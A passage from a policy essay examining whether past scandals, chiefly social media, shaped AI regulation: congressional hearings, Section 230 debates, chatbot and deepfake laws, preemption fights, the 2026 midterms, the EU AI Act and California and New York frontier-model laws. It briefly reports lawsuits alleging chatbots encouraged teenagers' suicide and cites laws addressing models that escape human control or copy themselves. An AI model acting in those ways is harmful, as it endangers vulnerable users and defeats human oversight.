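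Because neither version had the required alerting system, Congress exempted both from the deadline in December 2022, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. One of these was a better way of measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air, a reading that had been wrong in both crashes. Boeing (2026) lists an enhanced system of this kind among the MAX 10's features. Boeing also had to redesign part of the engine housing, which could overheat, and this added to the delay. It withdrew a request for a temporary exemption after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024.

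The 777X is a better test because it is a different aircraft, a large long-distance jet that Boeing developed from the 1990s 777. Boeing had originally promised it to airlines for 2020, and it first flew in January of that year. In January 2021 the company postponed delivery to late 2023, citing both its updated view of certification requirements around the world and weak demand during the pandemic.

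In May 2021 the FAA wrote to Boeing that the 777X was not ready for the next stage, in which the agency's own pilots join the test flights. It gave technical reasons. Boeing had not supplied enough data or adequate safety assessments, the software of a central electronic system was immature, and during a test flight in December 2020 the nose had moved without the pilots commanding it. The FAA thought certification unlikely before mid-2023, and it did not allow the next stage to begin until July 2024.

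The 737 MAX is not among these reasons. An uncommanded movement of the nose would worry any regulator, but it was bound to worry the FAA more after two crashes that began in much the same way. The demand for complete assessments also fits an agency that had been embarrassed by how little it knew about the MAX. The FAA might have delayed the 777X even without the crashes, but probably not for three years, because it had previously left more of this work to Boeing.

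Most of the later delay had other causes. In August 2024 Boeing stopped the test flights after finding cracks in a part that connects the engine to the wing. It postponed the first delivery to 2026 and then to 2027. In September 2026 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced further delays and blamed them on the engines, which were still awaiting approval, according to the German report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. The engine maker, GE Aerospace, had found that a seal wore out too soon, but its finance chief was confident that this would not prevent entry into service in 2027 (KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026)). By late November certification was heading for another delay, according to Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026). Attributing the whole delay since 2020 to the MAX crashes would therefore greatly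 exaggerate their effect.

### The power to approve before sale

The FAA and FDA both existed before the scandal, and both could stop a product before anyone bought it. A cautious official at either agency can ask for more data without needing a new law or public outcry, and the company has to wait because the burden of proof is on the applicant. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, had to justify its asbestos ban in court.

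The FDA's treatment of food suggests that the power to require approval before sale matters more than having a single agency. In the 1990s the FDA demanded years of trials for a new drug but let companies sell genetically modified crops without formal approval, because American law did not generally require approval for new foods. Its reputation for protecting the public from thalidomide did not make it strict about these crops. Fat substitutes, which the hostile reviewer of Carpenter's book listed among the delayed products, did legally need approval, as food additives.

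European governments had the power to approve GM crops, and they used it to halt approvals after the beef scandal, although no single agency had judged both products. So a scandal about one technology can make approval of another stricter when the people who decide on approval answer to voters.

For medicines and aircraft, most of the evidence concerns the next product of the same kind. A stricter review of the 777X after the 737 MAX is closer to what happened to reactors after Three Mile Island than to spillover from one technology to another. The 1962 amendments reached a new technology when companies began to make drugs by genetic engineering. The first of these drugs, human insulin from modified bacteria, had to meet the standards of safety and efficacy that Congress had adopted after thalidomide. But the FDA approved it in 1982 after only about five months, years before a German court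 stopped Hoechst's insulin plant. Thalidomide determined what the manufacturer had to prove, but there is little sign that it made officials suspicious of the new method.

Electric air taxis could provide a similar test in aviation. In 2022 the FAA changed the legal category it would use to certify them, which manufacturers feared would slow them down. The FAA said existing rules did not suit aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings, so the change is weak evidence that the agency was applying a lesson from the MAX. Correspondence like the 2021 letter about the 777X would show whether officials now question air taxi makers more closely about automated flight controls.

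No such agency reviewed social media or chatbots before they reached the public. Facebook did not have to prove that its service was safe for teenagers, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without applying to a regulator. The European Commission has since gained powers over the most capable models, but companies do not need its approval before each release. American officials who regretted how the country had handled social media could not respond by refusing an AI company's application or demanding more data. Stricter rules for AI had to come from legislators, who would first have to agree on what had gone wrong with social media.

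## Whether lawmakers who regret social media legislate on AI

By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, American legislators had a lot to regret about social media. Almost no bill regulating it has become law this century, according to Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media. Here Comes AI*, and the exceptions were narrow or had little effect. In 2024, for example, Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, mainly for national security reasons, but the Trump administration delayed enforcement for a year. Any lawmakers who regret this record have had three and a half years since Blumenthal's first hearing to legislate on AI.

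### What senators thought was possible

Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI between May 2023 and September 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes, a few lines at a time, looking for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators accepted. Three came up often: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies had to lead it because China would build AI on its own values.

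Senators tended to drop the industry's caveats. Altman hoped AI would one day help with cancer and climate change but admitted that his company's current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's productive uses without that caveat. He also dismissed some experts' request for a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen" and comparing the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Coons, who had warned against being as late with AI as with social media, also worried that China was making its AI reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

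Leach argues that these ideas made it seem unrealistic or un-American to slow the technology or limit the power of its developers. Some of the evidence only partly supports this. Leach treats the belief that AI is unstoppable as coming from the industry, but Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, used the same image at the third. Leach also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry were either almost half or well over half.

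Senators kept returning to their regret over social media at the first hearing, but it is not one of the three themes. Leach's method would probably have missed it, because it came from the senators themselves. The study helps explain how senators could regret the past and still propose modest rules. A senator who regrets that Congress acted late, but thinks nobody can slow AI down, will look for rules about how companies use it, such as what a chatbot may say to a child.

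Attention did not fade the way Downs described. In November 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had spent much of the current Congress on harm to children online, including from AI chatbots. Two months earlier, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) had found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI, though perhaps not quickly.

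### Bills written to avoid another Section 230

In June 2023, a month after the first hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny generative AI companies Section 230 protection. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and a single objection was enough to stop it.

Senators were still hearing requests for such a law in March 2026, including one from Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) gives two explanations of what went wrong in 1996.

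The first view is that the statute was at fault. A court had held the online service Prodigy liable as a publisher because it moderated its users' posts, which punished the company for behaving responsibly. Congress then protected platforms that remove material in good faith, which Carson thinks was reasonable, but it also gave them broad immunity for what they leave up. On this view, courts could have worked out the limits of liability for that material case by case.

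The second explanation is that the courts are to blame. Before 1996, a distributor that knew about particular harmful material and did nothing could be liable for it. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 had removed this liability too, so platforms were immune even after someone told them about a specific harm. Later rulings extended the immunity to recommendation algorithms and product design.

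Carson calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry rather than how. When Congress passed it, only 7% of Americans had internet access, and Facebook did not launch until eight years later. Section 230's immunity stopped courts from developing rules, and federal law overrode state laws. By the time the harm was clear, Congress could hardly agree on any change.

Carson argued that Section 230 doesn't apply to AI, because it covers content from "another" provider and a company that trains a model helps create what the model writes. He still wanted Congress to say so, since courts had improvised before when they lacked guidance. He was more worried about preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. If Congress blocked the states and wrote no rules itself, he said, it would repeat the mistake of 1996. He would accept preemption as part of a real federal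 system, which could include liability standards that agencies could revise, independent audits or compulsory insurance.

The comparison shows well how hard an early decision can be to reverse, but it is less exact about lawsuits. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025, made an exception for generally applicable law, so a bereaved family might still have sued an AI company for negligence. Section 230 has often blocked such suits against online platforms. Carson also has a political stake, as a leader of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that support candidates who favour AI rules.

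Carson and ITIF, the think tank that warned against regulating AI early, both object to making lasting decisions about an industry that nobody yet understands. They seem to disagree completely because ITIF worries about imposing duties too early, while Carson worries about granting immunity too early.

In 2023 senators concluded from social media that they should act sooner and let injured families sue. The second lesson had more influence on the bills that followed. Hawley and Durbin wrote one that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. In November 2026 they introduced another to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Mollenkamp reports that Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told their subcommittee that without this second bill the right to sue would exist in name only.

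Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote the GUARD Act, the main federal bill on children and chatbots. It would require AI companies to check every user's age, stop offering "AI companions" to minors, and have chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. Anyone who knowingly developed a chatbot that could encourage a minor to commit suicide or engage in sexually explicit conduct would face a fine of $100,000. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in the spring of 2026.

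Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, told Wake Up To Politics that the bill defined a companion so broadly that it could keep under-18s off ChatGPT, even for homework. He thought this would violate their right to receive information. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, replied that in one lawsuit against OpenAI, a boy's conversations had begun with homework and later turned to suicide.

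State legislators were much more active. In 2025 all 50 states considered AI bills, and 38 adopted about a hundred measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Legislators, including some Republicans, introduced even more bills in 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). Lawmakers had mostly given up on broad laws, such as those that would have held developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them. The newer bills were narrower, and many dealt with chatbots and children.

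### What became law and what stalled

Congress has passed one law on a harm familiar from social media that AI made worse. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

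Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in 2024, after a classmate of Elliston Berry, a Texas girl, used an AI app to make fake nude images of her and shared them on Snapchat. Members of Congress had tried and failed for years to create a federal crime of this kind, mostly with real photographs in mind. AI images helped them succeed, and the law covers real photographs too. Here a new harm from AI led Congress to regulate an old harm on social media, the reverse of what regretful senators had described.

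The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the main bill on social media itself, did worse. Its Senate version would impose a "duty of care", requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91–3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In 2026, House members revised the bill and Blumenthal declared the result "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

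The House nonetheless passed a package of online safety bills 267–117 at the end of June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes this duty as the main difference between the two chambers, though both had bipartisan support for some kind of action.

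On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The four bills it advanced that day covered both addictive design and AI chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators were therefore handling social media and AI together, which tied chatbot rules to a dispute about social media that Congress had failed to settle for years. In October lawmakers still had no consensus, but Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to include a minimum age for social media in a compromise after the elections (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

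Several states acted in the meantime. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to detect signs that a user is thinking of suicide and refer the person to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since January 2026. Companies must publish their procedures for preventing conversations that encourage suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Graham wanted the same remedy for the mother of the bullied child, though he was talking about social media and federal law.

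California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed the law. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the companies could rule out certain harms. Newsom said it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots, an objection Jung later made to the GUARD Act.

| Measure | Harm it deals with | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Intimate images published without consent | Law since May 2025 |
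| New York's law on AI companions | Suicide; users who forget they are talking to a machine | In force since November 2025 |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content | In force since January 2026 |
| KOSA | Compulsive use and other harms on social media | Competing House and Senate versions |
| GUARD Act | Companion chatbots for minors | Approved by a Senate committee |
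| DEFIANCE Act | Sexual deepfakes, through civil suits | Passed by the Senate in January 2026; House had not taken it up by mid-November |
| Hawley and Durbin's liability bill | Child sexual abuse on platforms | Part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill |

In November 2026, a few weeks before he retired, Durbin still hoped to get his liability proposal passed as part of the annual defence bill.

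Courts may block chatbot laws after they are enacted. Federal judges have blocked several state laws that restrict minors' use of social media, ruling that they probably violate freedom of speech. Companies could make similar arguments against chatbot laws, especially those that require age checks. Requirements to tell users that they are talking to a machine would probably be easier to defend.

### The attempt to stop the states

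While states were drafting these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them for ten years. The ban was in Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had sponsored KOSA with Blumenthal, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, with exceptions for some laws protecting children and artists. She then rejected the compromise, saying that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal laws such as KOSA and a privacy law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

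Blackburn's explanation is probably the most direct evidence that failure on social media affected a decision about AI. She had other reasons too, since Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The vote count also makes the opposition look larger than it was, because supporters of the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they had lost. But Blackburn was resisting a plan that a president from her own party, the Republicans, supported, and Congress's unfinished work on social media gave her a respectable reason to do so.

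The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits and funding. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of using either, according to ABC News, and states had continued to pass AI laws.

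The administration had also promised not to target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, so chatbot laws for minors were among the safest for a state to pass. Politicians who agreed on little else about AI agreed to leave state child protection laws in place, which suggests that the issue's political strength did not depend on regret over social media.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived preemption in a milder form. Their draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years while setting some federal rules. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Members of both parties criticised it harshly, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced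 AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft at least offered something in exchange for the state laws, as Carson had demanded. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals with the most capable models.

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, regards the episode as a narrow escape, arguing that the ban would have wiped out several states' laws on advanced AI models before they took effect. She also disputes the administration's claim that regulation would hand the lead to China, because California has had such a law since January 2026 and is still home to many of the leading companies. A few months is too short to settle that dispute, but the law has not driven the industry out.

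### Juries and old law

In the spring of 2026, juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe found social media companies liable for harming young people. The Los Angeles case, against Meta and YouTube, concerned a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. New Mexico's attorney general brought the Santa Fe case against Meta. Congress had been happy to let the courts take the lead, according to Wake Up To Politics.

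The Los Angeles plaintiff avoided Section 230 by suing over the product instead of the posts. Her lawyers argued that features such as endless scrolling and automatic video play were negligently designed, and that a company is responsible for its own design even if users supply the content. Appeal courts could still disagree, since some earlier rulings had extended Section 230 immunity to design.

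Lawyers used the same approach against chatbots before either jury reached a verdict. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her lawyers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represented many families suing social media companies. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

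This is a spillover through shared personnel, like the one Meyer and Whittier found between protest movements. The lawyers knew from years of work on social media which arguments would survive, and the spillover did not need a new statute or a change in public opinion. They might have sued Character.AI without that experience, but they would have had to develop the legal theory from scratch.

The verdicts came too late to explain the laws of 2025. They may have increased the pressure behind the bills that moved through both chambers that summer, but the Senate had already passed KOSA by a huge majority two years earlier.

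### Whether AI moved votes in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and people disagree about how much AI contributed. One reading is that voters wanted rules and chose candidates who offered them. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, and voted against development in all but one. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

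In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also describe the issue as important to the results.

The other reading is that AI decided very little. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said just 1% of respondents named AI as the reason for their vote, the lowest of any option. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the same respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

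The two polls are compatible because a voter can call five issues "major factors" but name only one as the main reason for a vote. The NBC question was therefore bound to produce a much higher figure. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI affected votes through the economy, worries about corruption and a sense that the government served the wealthy. That is plausible but hard to test with a poll that lists AI as a separate issue.

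Election spending is weaker evidence than it looks. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But Republicans lost almost everywhere, so many of those candidates would have lost anyway. The industry's side was also outspent. Gage counts $27.9 million from groups that opposed strict rules and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter ones.

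Little of this anger concerned harms that people knew from social media. Data centres use land and electricity, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Facebook had data centres too, but people's complaints about it were never about those. At a public discussion, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, did connect voters' frustration with AI to a long-standing distrust of large technology companies, particularly social media platforms, but he offered this as an interpretation. No survey has shown that the voters most hostile to Facebook were the ones who voted against data centres.

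The election may still affect future law. In September, Congress seemed unlikely to do anything about AI before the vote except pass a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Hashim now expects a strong bill early in 2027, partly because Democrats will need fewer Republican votes, though Trump would have to sign it. If such a bill becomes law, the more immediate cause will be the change of majority, which itself had many causes.

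### Memories of social media or harm from chatbots

The main alternative explanation to regret is that legislators were responding to chatbots hurting children, and it fits the timing better. Senators from both parties publicly expressed regret about social media in May 2023, but New York and California did not pass their chatbot laws until 2025. California's bill appeared in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself. They and Garcia were among the parents who testified before Hawley's subcommittee in September, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October.

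A current harm that people can see seems to do more to prompt regulation than an old one they remember, at least when the new rule has no powerful opponent nearby. Regret about social media should have helped KOSA more than any other bill, since KOSA deals with social media directly, but it has been stuck for years. Voters restricted data centres in dozens of places without any precedent from social media.

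But the bills do show signs of the older controversy. Their age checks and reminders to take a break were already common in proposals about social media. The first version of California's bill would also have barred chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, a practice often criticized in social media. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill, so most of its protection against compulsive use never became law. Reminders that a chatbot is not human, by contrast, address a danger that social media never posed in this form.

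Some of the people involved give both explanations. Turkheimer told Wake Up To Politics that members of Congress did not want to repeat the mistakes of the social media era, and that more children were calling his organisation's hotline about chatbots. Newsom mentioned social media and chatbots together when he signed California's law, and spoke of young people harmed by unregulated technology. That same day he also signed a law requiring warning labels on social media. A wish to protect children online could have produced both laws, without either technology influencing the rules for the other.

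State laws offer a rough test. New York and California passed laws against addictive social media feeds in 2024 and chatbot laws in 2025. Utah restricted minors' use of social media in 2023 and passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025. This fits the idea that legislators and their staff applied their experience with social media to AI. However, several other states that had restricted social media, such as Arkansas and Louisiana, were not among the first to regulate companion chatbots, and California regulates most things early.

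Regret over social media therefore seems to have affected who wrote the AI bills and what those bills borrowed, while the deaths determined when legislatures acted. In Congress, its clearest effect was helping to keep states free to legislate, because Blackburn refused to give up state laws while KOSA was unfinished. Most of the new rules came from the states, and lawyers pursued liability in court without waiting for Congress.

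## Whether the resulting rules reach frontier AI

Laws on chatbots and deepfakes deal mostly with harms that parents already knew from social media. They do little about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. Many researchers fear that such models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that developers could lose control of them. Anger over social media should eventually lead to stricter rules for these models too if scandals increase scrutiny in general, but if scandals lead lawmakers to focus on the wrong target, the rules will stop at children, addictive feeds and fake images.

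Comparing AI with social media can draw even specialists toward the familiar harms. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, campaigned against catastrophic risks from AI, yet its *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* (2024) asked readers to think of "extraordinarily addictive content feeds" rather than bioweapons and cyberattacks. The paper warned of a society like the one in the film *WALL-E*, whose people do little except watch screens. It also predicted that the next wave of AI would be agents, systems that use software tools and act with little supervision, but said little about what agents might do.

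The laws on frontier developers are better evidence about legislation than a single campaign article, because their drafters had to name the harms they wanted to prevent.

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so a model with many uses had no obvious place in it. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) attributes the change to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which surprised European policymakers.

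General-purpose AI was on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT. According to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a compromise text that EU governments negotiated during 2022 already covered it. They adopted their position on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot have drafted it in response. Their version put general-purpose AI on the same level as high-risk systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties specifically for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. ChatGPT probably explains why Parliament wanted more than the governments did, and why the deal of December 2023 included a stricter tier for the most powerful models.

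Expert warnings arrived in the same months, so the two influences are hard to separate. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act, including its two lead negotiators, replied that they found parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by that autumn, politicians in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament were discussing AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

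Social media had some influence on the AI Act. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term also used in the Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and the manipulation of elections, and the Commission supervises them directly. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar role over general-purpose models. Under its preamble, a model built into one of those platforms normally counts as meeting the corresponding AI duties if the platform complies with the older law. The shared term is weak evidence of a spillover, because bank regulators used it long before either law. The shared method of assessing and reducing risks and the explicit link between the two laws are better evidence that a spillover reached the AI Act as enacted.

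The AI Act takes its method from the platform law but covers a wider range of harms. Its preamble lists disinformation, discrimination and invasions of privacy, which people knew from social media, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control or copy themselves. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also included both kinds of harm, naming threats to fundamental rights, nuclear incidents and loss of control.

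The EU AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and publish a summary of the training data. A company whose model carries systemic risk must also test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most large developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but Tech Policy Press reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign.

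### California's second attempt and New York's law

American states had no half-finished AI law to add a chapter to, so their legislators wrote separate bills for frontier models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. He presented it partly as a chance to apply lessons from a decade in which new technology had grown unchecked. Blumenthal had told the Senate something similar.

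The content of the bill owed more to expert warnings. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement in which leading scientists and chief executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and be able to shut a model down. According to the California Legislature's summary, they would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026 and had to show the unredacted report to the attorney general on request.

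Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, regardless of how they were used. He said it could therefore miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he appointed a group of experts to advise him.

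In June 2025 the experts published a report that discussed earlier technologies at length. They drew on early choices about internet security and on tobacco and oil companies, which had known about the dangers of their products long before the public did. They recommended that frontier developers disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. This is a spillover to frontier AI from scandals about cigarettes and climate change. The lesson was about companies that conceal what they know, so it applies to a model that can help design a virus as well as to lung cancer. A lesson about one kind of injury, such as a child's addiction to a social media feed, is much harder to transfer.

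Wiener put much of this advice into a new bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly called it narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* contrasts SB 1047's "do no harm" with SB 53's "show your work". The bill covered catastrophic risks, at first defined as those that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A later Assembly analysis puts the death threshold at 50.

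Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the findings at the beginning of the law, legislators refer to the expert group and warn of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but do not mention social media.

According to Brookings, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that includes independent assessments and protection for unreleased models. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before release. Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

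New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored. Gounardes had also sponsored the state's 2024 law against addictive social media feeds. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. She described it as building on that law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

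| Law | What prompted it | Harm covered | Main duty | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Talks that began before ChatGPT, then ChatGPT and expert warnings | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to rights | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Enforcement: Commission has questioned two companies |
| California's SB 1047 | Expert warnings | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Take reasonable care to prevent harm; yearly audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
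| California's SB 53 | The veto and the expert report | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Publish safety plans, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Expert warnings, then California's law | Mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Australia's planned law | Earlier plans, then the Medicare breach | Cyber incidents and models that misbehave | Report incidents, allow independent checks | Proposal: bill due in 2027 |

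None of the four measures that reached a final vote in a legislature began with a social media scandal, which is evidence against the simple version of the "more scrutiny" view. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany also wrote rules about dangers that social media never posed, which is evidence against the "wrong target" view.

There has been little enforcement in the United States. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

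### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

The "wrong target" view assumes that attention is limited, so worry about one harm leaves less for others. The best test of this assumption concerns the opposite complaint. Critics of AI companies often complain that talk of human extinction distracts from discrimination and other present harms. In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today.

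Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

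Headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Based on their figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points in the third experiment is unlikely.

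Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so. This could mean that people can worry about both, or that they cared so much about immediate harms from the start that five headlines were unlikely to change their minds. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

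The "wrong target" view requires that familiar harms displace concern about catastrophe, and the experiments do not settle whether they do. Hoes and Gilardi focus on the reverse question, whether warnings about catastrophe distract from immediate harms. But one of their groups read only about immediate harms, and their data are public, so other researchers could check whether that group worried less about catastrophe than the control group did. Because those headlines were about AI's own harms, researchers would come closer to testing the historical claim if they showed people a social media scandal and then asked about loss of control of AI.

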